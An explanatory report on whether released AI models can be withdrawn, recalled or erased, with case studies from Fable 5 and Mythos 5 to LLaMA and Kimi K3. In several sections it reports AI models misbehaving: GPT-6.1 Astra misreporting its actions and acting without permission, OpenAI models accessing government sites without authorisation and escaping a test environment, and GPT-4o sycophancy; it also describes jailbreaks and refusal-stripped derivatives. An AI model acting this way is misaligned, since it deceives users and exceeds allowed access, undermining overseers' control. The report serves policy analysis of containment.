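# Can a released frontier AI model be recalled, contained or made final?

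## What would it mean to recall an AI model, contain it or make it final?

An AI model is a computer program that learned its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. When a company releases a model, people outside the company can use it, either over a network or on their own machines. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, can write software and answer expert questions in science, and the same abilities can help someone break into a computer network or work on a pathogen. A developer or a government may therefore want to undo a release, for instance if a danger emerges that testers missed. Whether they can depends mostly on who holds copies. Sometimes a developer or its users instead want a release that nobody can undo.

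Containment means limiting who can hold, run or modify a model. Finality is a term from finance for the point after which nobody can reverse a transfer of money or securities. For an AI model, it is the point after which nobody can reverse the release. Recall is the least precise of the three terms because people use it for several different aims.

### Weights and what it takes to run them

A company that releases or withholds a model is mainly releasing or withholding a file of numbers. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explained in a 2024 report on open models that a model uses numerical parameters to turn an input, such as a user's question, into an output. Training sets the values of these parameters, called weights, using a great many examples. The weights do nothing until someone loads them into the memory of suitable chips and runs code that applies them to the input.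 That code has to match the model's architecture, which is the arrangement in which the numbers act on one another.

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of weights times the space each one takes. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion weights, so it fills 405 gigabytes at one byte per weight and 810 gigabytes at two bytes, its original precision. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that even the one-byte version needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips. At about $25,000 each, eight chips cost about $200,000, excluding servers and electricity, though a user can also rent the machines from a cloud company. Some later models are larger. The weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 take up at least 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*.

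Storing a copy is cheap by comparison, since a 405-gigabyte file fits on an ordinary external drive. An owner who can't afford to run the model today might keep the copy until chips get cheaper, so anyone trying to recall a model has to find the idle copies too.

### Closed models, open-weight models and their derivatives

The weights of a closed model stay with the developer and the hosts it chooses. Everyone else sends requests over a network, through an app or an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, set out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are all free to use. For recall, the point at which the weights become downloadable matters far more than any other boundary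 on that scale. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts its "critical boundary" in the same place. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, since their developers keep the training data and training code private, but this makes little difference to recall because a holder needs only the weights and some code to run them.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the behaviour of an existing model. It takes much less data and computing power than the original training. A hospital might use it to teach a model the style of its medical notes, and a hostile user might use it to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests.

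Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student picks up some of the teacher's abilities without anyone copying the teacher's weights, so access to the teacher over a network can be enough to distill it.

A derivative is a modified version of a released model. People make derivatives by fine-tuning a model, quantizing it (storing each weight at lower precision), pruning it (deleting some of the weights) or merging it with other models. They upload the results, which others download and modify again. "Abliterated" is slang for a model that someone has altered so that it stops refusing requests. Searching for the word on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, brings up more than 8,000 entries, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Those entries probably include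 many near-duplicates, but the original developers made few of them and may not know most of them exist.

### Four goals that people call recall

"Recalling" an AI model can reasonably mean two very different things. At a US Senate hearing in 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Senator Richard Blumenthal discussed how to "recall" dangerous models from the market (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023, *Deployment Corrections*). For a model on its developer's own servers, that means ending a service. When Bengio and colleagues write that nobody can recall published weights, they mean getting files back from strangers.

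Larch is a hypothetical AI model. Its developer sells access to it over the internet for six months, then publishes the weights, and 40,000 people download them. A month later, a researcher discovers that Larch can reliably explain how to open a common type of electronic door lock.

**Withdrawal** means ending the supply. The developer can do this in an afternoon by closing the service and deleting the download page, both of which it controls. After that, nobody new can get Larch from its developer, but 40,000 people still have it. The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was a withdrawal in this sense.

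**Recall** means getting those copies back or disabling them. The developer needs either cooperation from the people who hold them, most of whom it can't identify, or a mechanism in the files that stops them from working. A recall may still partly succeed. If 30,000 holders delete the file on request, fewer people can use Larch to open locks, just as a car recall does some good even if some owners ignore it.

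**Erasure** means destroying every copy of the weights, including backups, the developer's own disks and, on any sensible reading, the derivatives, which contain Larch's weights in altered form. It fails if one copy survives on a forgotten drive. Although a holder can prove that a copy exists by running it, a developer that had erased Larch would never be sure of it, because nobody can prove that no copy remains.

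**Removing the ability from the world** is harder still. Suppose the developer somehow erased Larch. The locks would still be at risk if a rival's model could explain the same trick, if someone had distilled Larch while the service was running, or if a user had written the instructions down. Real models are similar enough for this to matter. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's closed frontier models on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. One test is weak evidence that the models are equally useful in practice, but erasing gpt-oss-120b alone would probably have removed very little of that ability from the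 world.

The order is partly logical. A recall achieves little while the developer is still distributing new copies, and a complete erasure is a recall that reaches everyone who has a copy. For a model that never left its developer's machines, withdrawal, recall and erasure are nearly the same task, because the developer has all the copies. Removing the ability is about as hard for such a model as for a released one.

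### Who holds the copies

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues listed what a developer can do while it alone controls access to a model. It can block particular users or admit only approved ones, cap the number of requests, filter the outputs, reduce how much text the model can take in at once and forbid high-stakes uses. The most drastic options are to pull the model from the market, cut the power to the machines or destroy the model. The list still describes hosted models well, but O'Brien and colleagues say such restrictions are largely unenforceable for open models. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, add that the developer of an open-weight model can still monitor and patch the version it hosts, but has no control over the copies that others have downloaded.

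Some arrangements fall between a single host and a public download, with a few outsiders holding the model. Most often, these outsiders are cloud companies. Amazon Bedrock, for example, is a service that sells access to many developers' models. AWS's *Data protection* explains that Amazon makes a "deep copy" of the developer's software for running and training the model. It puts the copy in accounts that Amazon's own team operates and the developer cannot enter, with a separate account in each region where the service is available. The developer can't delete those copies itself. It has to ask Amazon, and presumably has a contract that obliges Amazon to comply, so it still has some control, but only through Amazon.

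Vetted partners are organisations that the developer has checked and gives access to before the public. Some use the model without ever holding its weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that Z.AI, a Chinese developer, first let chosen security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Other partners run the model inside networks that the developer cannot reach. Anthropic told a US appeals court in April 2026 that it has no visibility into its technology and no "kill switch" for it once the Pentagon has deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had a motive to stress its lack of control, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk, and Newsday (2026) described the statement as an attempt to debunk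 that label. If the statement is accurate, a developer can be unable to switch off a model even when that model is closed to the public.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over three million times a month from Hugging Face alone, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

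| Form of release | Who holds the weights | Monitoring | Patching | Revoking access | Shutting down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The developer | Yes | Yes, for all users at once | Yes, user by user | Yes |
| Several cloud hosts | The developer and each host | Partly, with the host's help | Yes, once each host installs the new version | Through the host | Through each host in turn |
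| Vetted partners who run the model themselves | The developer and each partner | Only what the partner reports | Only if the partner installs the new version | By agreement with the partner | By agreement with the partner |
| Public download | Anyone | None | The developer can publish a fix, and holders can ignore it | No | Only the developer's own service and download page |

A model often fits several rows at once, and the most open of them determines what the developer can undo. Models can move only toward more open rows. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but Tse and colleagues observe that nobody can close an open-weight model afterwards. Some of them work at Z.AI, which publishes open weights itself, so opponents of open release are not the only people who make this point. A thief could also move a closed model into the bottom row, although Bengio and colleagues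 knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

### Why published weights cannot be rolled back, and three kinds of finality

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing the field has to a consensus document, with contributions from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. It says that for open-weight models there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model from their own pages, which Bengio and colleagues think is a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, but a determined one can still get the model from anybody who stored it locally or uploaded it elsewhere. Developers can't make sure every copy is repaired, either. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only offer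 the fix, and products built on the old version keep the flaw until their makers choose to update.

A released model remains available as long as one holder keeps the file and is willing to share it, so the argument doesn't depend on how many copies survive. Some developers have released models in a way that leaves no central page to delete. NTIA gives the example of Mistral AI, a French company that released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a system in which users pass a file directly to one another.

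The *International AI Safety Report* describes **physical finality**, which means that nobody can gather the copies in. A release has **legal finality** if nobody has the right to undo it. Larch's developer might have published the model under a licence that forbids using it for burglary, and a court might order a burglar to delete the file. The release would then not be legally final, but a holder whom the court can't find could still keep the file, and NTIA notes that licences with conduct rules can be hard to enforce. A hosted model could be legally final without being physically final if its developer had signed a binding contract to keep it running for ten years. The developer could switch it off in minutes but would have no right to do so.

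**Practical finality** means that undoing the release would take more resources than anyone will commit. It is a matter of degree and depends partly on the model's size. Large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, as NTIA points out, so there are operators who can receive takedown requests. A government that pressed a few dozen cloud companies might take most of the running copies of a very large model offline, even if idle copies remained elsewhere. A small model running on thousands of laptops has no comparable group of operators to press.

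A closed model can also gradually become final in practice, even if no copy ever leaves the company. Customers build on it, and in some industries a sudden shutdown could do serious economic harm or even cause deaths. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw their models as customers depend on them more. The early withdrawals they cite were easy because not many customers had come to rely on the models. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days.

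## Can a model that runs only on its developer's servers be withdrawn?

A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, even one with very many users. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which it said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and with a sister model, Claude Mythos 5. Both models returned less than three weeks later. The withdrawal worked, but it may have removed very little of the ability that worried the US government.

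### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that look for security flaws in order to fix them. Anthropic was cautious because Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

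Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud hosts, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. It received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

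The letter required a licence under export-control law before any foreign national could use the models, but it did not tell Anthropic to switch them off for everyone. The department had never before applied that law to a model in this way, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order covered a Canadian engineer in California as well as a customer in Canada. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked all users. A host can block one group without blocking everyone only if it can tell who belongs to that group, and a working credit card does not establish an account holder's citizenship.

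Anthropic also needed other companies to act. It asked AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to an AWS notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Notion, which makes workplace software, announced at 11:04 p.m. Eastern time that it had disabled Fable 5 in its product. Its customers' automated agents would instead use Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, as Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026) records.

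Some models closely related to the two stayed in use after the order. Anthropic had earlier given about 200 organisations access to a version called Mythos Preview, and some of them still had it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed blocked, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on its own services the next day and promised to restore it at the cloud hosts as quickly as possible. To have the controls lifted, the company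 had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

### What changed before Fable 5 returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier to catch the technique in Amazon's report, and says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before, including some routine coding and debugging.

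Anthropic reported no change to the underlying model. The repair is outside the weights, so it works only where Anthropic or its hosts run the model.

Amazon's technique had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model. Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model, so anyone who had downloaded it could have continued this kind of work throughout the suspension.

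A user whose request Fable 5 blocks now gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities in these tests. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and might refuse some of these requests, but the new classifier probably changed which model answers more than it removed the behaviour from Anthropic's service.

### The government's case, and the problem of withdrawing one model among many

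Amazon's report described only a few flaws, but it convinced US officials that jailbreaks exposing more dangerous abilities were coming soon, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. One official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, it matters little that Kimi K2.7 can find the same vulnerabilities, because only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using a much more capable model, and somebody had just got past them.

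Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had already unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic denies this and says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

Officials also complained about Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source close to Anthropic denied any refusal, and that Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that the limits were also partly a response to a suspicion that a China-linked group had used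 Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call from Amazon. Kessler credited such assessments to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says researchers from the centre later tested both the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency order.

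Anthropic has the better evidence on what the jailbreak did, although it was testing its own product and badly wanted it back. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking the questions that ordinary defenders ask. According to SC Media, more than 100 security specialists signed an open letter that called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The signatories went further than Anthropic, which says Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model. Critics of the letter included Zack Korman, the cofounder of an AI security startup, who said its statements contradicted each other.

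The value of the withdrawal depends on which ability the government wanted to remove. Many models could find routine flaws in code, so withdrawing Fable 5 removed almost none of that ability from the world. Mythos 5's skill at harder attacks was exceptional, and withdrawing the model kept that skill from people who might have reached it through a broader jailbreak. Nobody had found such a jailbreak by June 30, but Anthropic expects that somebody eventually will.

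Any such benefit lasts only until other models catch up. According to the open letter, Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. If that is right, withdrawing the leading model would help for only a few months, and withdrawing a mid-ranked model would achieve almost nothing.

### GPT-4o: one model, three withdrawals

Developers also withdraw models without a government order. Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI withdrew some version of GPT-4o from ChatGPT three times, and the second was much harder to sustain than the first.

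The first was the rollback of the overly flattering update. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. Anthropic later switched off two models in less time.

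OpenAI could have avoided the rollback. Some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its formal tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of those tests specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying customers had wanted more time to move their work to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. There was no technical obstacle to the removal, but people had been using GPT-4o for about 15 months, whereas Fable 5 had been public for less than four days when Anthropic switched it off. The contrast fits the worry of O'Brien and colleagues that a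 model gets harder to withdraw as customers come to depend on it, though OpenAI had no safety emergency to weigh against the complaints.

The third withdrawal was not reversed. OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model on a given day, but that is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users, so retiring even a rarely used model can disappoint many people. OpenAI made no change to the API at the time, so other companies' software could still use GPT-4o after it left ChatGPT. Retiring a model from a product also doesn't require the developer to delete the weights.

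### GPT-6.1 Astra: stopping before release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the BBC that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. The model was not always honest with users about what it had done and sometimes acted without their permission.

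After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them perfectly. The Astra decision is consistent with that promise. It was also much easier to carry out than a withdrawal, because the public had no access to the model, no customer had built a product on it, and OpenAI had no public service to replace.

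Cancelling a release doesn't prevent harm during development. OpenAI's models accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and an OpenAI system broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. The company also suspended training of its most powerful models after one of them (not GPT-6.1 Astra) exploited a flaw in its network settings and got answers from an outside chatbot. A developer of systems that can act on other people's computers needs to be able to stop training and testing as well as public access.

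### What a shutdown leaves behind

Users keep whatever the model has already given them. Anyone who got working attack code from Fable 5 on June 11 would still have had it on June 13, and it would have remained useful until somebody fixed the flaw it exploited. Users also keep beneficial outputs, such as repairs to a company's software. A developer that hosts its own model may still be able to find out who received what. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It could search the retained conversations for misuse even after the service had closed.

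A rival may also have saved a model's answers for distillation. Shutting down the service stops the rival from collecting more answers, but not from using those it already has. Albergotti raised the possibility of China copying Mythos this way but did not report that it had happened.

Suspending a model can also harm businesses built around it. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government over the suspension. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, and it called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). As a plaintiff, Legion has reason to describe its losses in strong terms, and it could still use Anthropic's other models. Notion managed with Opus 4.8. But customers can switch only if another model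 does the job well enough, which the developer of a hosted model can't guarantee.

The weights remain too, including copies held by cloud hosts. Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access, and later said it would "re-enable" access at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. This wording suggests that the hosts kept their copies throughout, which would have made it quicker to restore access. Erasing the model would have required Anthropic and every host to delete their copies.

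The number of such places can also grow. In September 2026, Amazon began offering a successor, Fable 5.1, in the part of its cloud that serves the US government. According to AWS (2026), Anthropic sets extra rules on data retention, safety review and access wherever a host offers the model. These rules give Anthropic more influence over how hosts provide the model, but the hosts still run it.

### Is the power to stop worth the disruption?

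Much of the harm from the June suspension fell on people who were trying to make software safer. Companies with early access to Mythos had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said the halt further shortened the time they had to prepare before attackers made full use of frontier AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access partway through its evaluations.

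The public evidence suggests that the suspension did little for safety. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak of Fable 5 that led to a harmful result, and the disputed behaviour was available elsewhere. But one doubtful use is weak evidence about the value of being able to suspend a model. If Amazon had found a jailbreak that unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do, closing off public access in under five hours might have prevented serious attacks. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it objected to the lack of a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

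A mistaken shutdown is also fairly easy to correct. Fable 5's users lost nearly three weeks and then got the model back, with somewhat more restrictive safeguards. This makes it reasonable to stop a hosted model on weaker evidence than a permanent ban would need. The evidence still has to show a real risk, though, and in June the government and the company had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

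Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on added ability if Anthropic's tests are right. A company shouldn't be the only judge of its own product, but an outside evaluator could apply the same criteria.

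A developer can often take a smaller step than closing the whole service. Before the June order, Anthropic cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos at the government's request, a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan. OpenAI's change to the system prompt took effect before its rollback began. The eventual fix for Fable 5 was a classifier. If the government and Anthropic had agreed on it on June 12, they might have needed only a brief pause, or a restriction on cybersecurity requests while Anthropic trained the classifier.

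Shutdowns that customers see as arbitrary could also make AI harder to shut down over time. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said after the suspension that a country relying on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, also quoted the lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh, who advised companies to start planning for AI models to become unavailable. One obvious way to prepare is to keep a downloaded open-weight model as a backup. If enough customers do that, more AI use will move to models that no developer or government can switch off.

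## What happens when published weights are taken down?

Taking down a published model does not remove the copies people have already made. Meta tried to stop the spread of its model LLaMA in 2023, and Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 in 2024, but Hugging Face still offered copies of both in the summer of 2026. When Google removed Gemma from one of its own services in 2025, it did not take down the published weights.

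### Meta's LLaMA, 2023

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights, only to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a noncommercial licence. A week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Approved researchers already had copies, so the leaker probably didn't need to break into Meta's computers.

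Users soon put the files on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta began asking for their removal. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes one request, which called a user's copy an "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". One popular source was shawwn's *llama-dl*, a GitHub page with a short script that downloaded all four sizes of the model in about 19 minutes. At 2:43 one morning, shawwn wrote that Meta had closed off the route the script used. Within 75 minutes, shawwn had copied everything to a commercial storage service and pointed the script there.

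On March 20, an agent for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against llama-dl. Other users had made hundreds of copies of the repository, and the agent alleged that all or most of them infringed too. GitHub therefore applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories, according to its note on Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023). An archived version of llama-dl contains only an explanatory page and a script for downloading the weights, so GitHub mostly removed directions to the weights. The weights themselves were on other servers, on BitTorrent and on the disks of everyone who had run the script.

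This kind of removal can also be temporary. If a user disputes a notice by filing a counter-notice, GitHub restores the content after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner sues, according to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*. The page by shawwn seems to have been back on GitHub by May 2024, though it is unclear whether a counter-notice was the reason.

In June 2023, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) asked Meta for records of its takedown notices. They warned that models like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". LLaMA has remained available so far. In June 2026, Hugging Face showed 189,033 downloads in a month for huggyllama's *llama-7b*, a copy of the smallest LLaMA model. The page asks people to use the files only if Meta has granted them access, which seems to rely on their honesty. A compressed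 version of the largest model, TheBloke's *LLaMA-65B-GGUF*, was still on the site in July 2026.

Meta may have lost interest in trying to remove copies. It went on to publish the weights of later models, including Llama 3.1, and had little reason to sue over a three-year-old model that it had already surpassed. What happened to LLaMA is therefore weak evidence about how much a determined company could remove.

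### Microsoft's WizardLM-2, 2024

Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 on April 15, 2024, and Microsoft deleted it a few hours later. By then, several people had already downloaded the files and uploaded them again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The WizardLM team told users that it had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces insults, threats and similar text. It promised to re-release the model after finishing the test.

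Microsoft had weaker grounds than Meta for making other people delete their copies, because it had released the weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that irrevocably allows anyone to copy and share them. One of the new uploads, alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, was still on Hugging Face in July 2026 and had 9,808 downloads in the previous month. People could apparently also use the model without downloading it. OpenRouter still advertised it on its *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page in June 2026, at 62 cents per million tokens (words or parts of words).

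OctoAI, a hosting company, began offering WizardLM-2 shortly before Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept the model available and had a testing firm, Vijil, run the kind of toxicity test that Microsoft had missed. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports an average pass rate of 98.3% across nine categories. Mixtral 8x22B, the Mistral AI model that Microsoft had fine-tuned to make WizardLM-2, scored 89.5%. OctoAI also reported that WizardLM-2 clearly outperformed an older Mixtral model, but its category scores for that model average 98.5%, about the same as WizardLM-2's.

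OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2, so it had reason to welcome a good result. But if the test was sound, Microsoft had withdrawn a model that was less toxic than the model it was built from, which anyone could still download.

### Google's Gemma, 2025

Google removed much less in the case of Gemma, its family of open-weight models, some of which are small enough to run on a phone. Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her and supplied links to fake news articles, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). On October 31, 2025, Google announced that Gemma was no longer available on AI Studio, a website where software developers try out models. Google said that people who weren't developers had been using Gemma there to answer factual questions, which it had never intended.

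Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, according to VentureBeat's *Developers beware*. Removing Gemma from AI Studio was a reasonable answer to the problem Google described, because casual visitors would no longer come across it there and take its answers for facts. It did not satisfy Blackburn, whose office told VentureBeat that companies should shut models down until they can control them. She wrote to Google's chief executive again on November 21. Google could also have closed the API, but it had no way to stop people from running copies they had already downloaded.

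### Kimi K3: publication under threat of sanctions

In July 2026, US officials threatened a Chinese developer with sanctions a few days before it was due to publish a model's weights. The developer published them on schedule.

Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 on July 16, at first only on its own platform, and promised to release the weights later, according to Webster and Xu's *Kimi's Tightrope*. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of having distilled Anthropic's Fable model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned the next day that if the US confirmed the theft of intellectual property, it might impose sanctions or put Moonshot on the Entity List of foreign organisations that face export restrictions. China's commerce ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law. Caixin Global also reports that 25 organisations, led by Nvidia's chief executive,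 Jensen Huang, signed a letter defending open models on July 24, and that the number of signatories had grown to 132 by the following Tuesday.

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face on Monday, July 27, in a 1.56-terabyte package. For the previous 11 days K3 had been a hosted model, which Moonshot could have withdrawn by closing its own service. Bessent's warning concerned how Moonshot had trained K3 rather than its release, so the case doesn't clearly test whether a government can stop a publication. But before July 27, a government that wanted to contain K3 had to persuade or compel only one company. After that, it would have had to do the same with an unknown number of people who had copies. About a week after the release, another Hugging Face user was already offering a copy, split into 96 files of roughly 17 gigabytes each.

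Moonshot AI has since published a successor to K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the same way. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that the company released the weights after first offering the model through its own apps and API. Even a complete recall of K3 would now leave a newer model of the same size in circulation.

K3's licence gives anyone free permission to copy, modify, share and sell the model, and it has no clause letting Moonshot revoke that permission from someone who follows the conditions. The main restriction applies to businesses that sell access to models. Such a business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*. A company that uses the model only internally needs no agreement. The agreement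 requirement was new with K3. The licence for K2, an earlier model, only required large commercial users to display the model's name, as Willison (2026) points out.

Webster and Xu call the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. They expect Moonshot to earn a share of the revenue from these agreements. The agreements also make Moonshot easier to regulate, because a signed contract is plainly a business transaction that the government could prohibit. A US cloud company that only downloads free weights may have no dealings with Moonshot to prohibit. Moonshot has therefore regained some influence over the large hosts and given governments some too, but neither has gained any over a laboratory that quietly runs its own copy.

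### How size slows copying and limits use

K3 is more than six times as large as the 235-gigabyte LLaMA package, but it fits on a single two-terabyte drive. Downloading K3 would take about 11 hours at 40 megabytes per second, the speed shawwn reported for one LLaMA download. It would take a little over two hours at 200 megabytes per second and about 35 hours on a home connection of 100 megabits per second. These times would rule out a casual download on a phone, but they would not stop someone who wants the model.

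Running K3 is much harder. Just holding the weights takes 20 Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each and cost about $500,000 in total, and the model needs more memory while it runs. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights at each step, about 104 billion out of 2.8 trillion according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*. This saves a lot of computation but much less memory, because the next step may need different weights. An owner can keep most of the weights in cheaper, slower memory, but then the model responds slowly.

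K3's package averages about 4.5 bits per weight, where many models use 16, so most of its weights must already be at low precision. The model could be compressed further, but much lower precision would probably make its answers worse.

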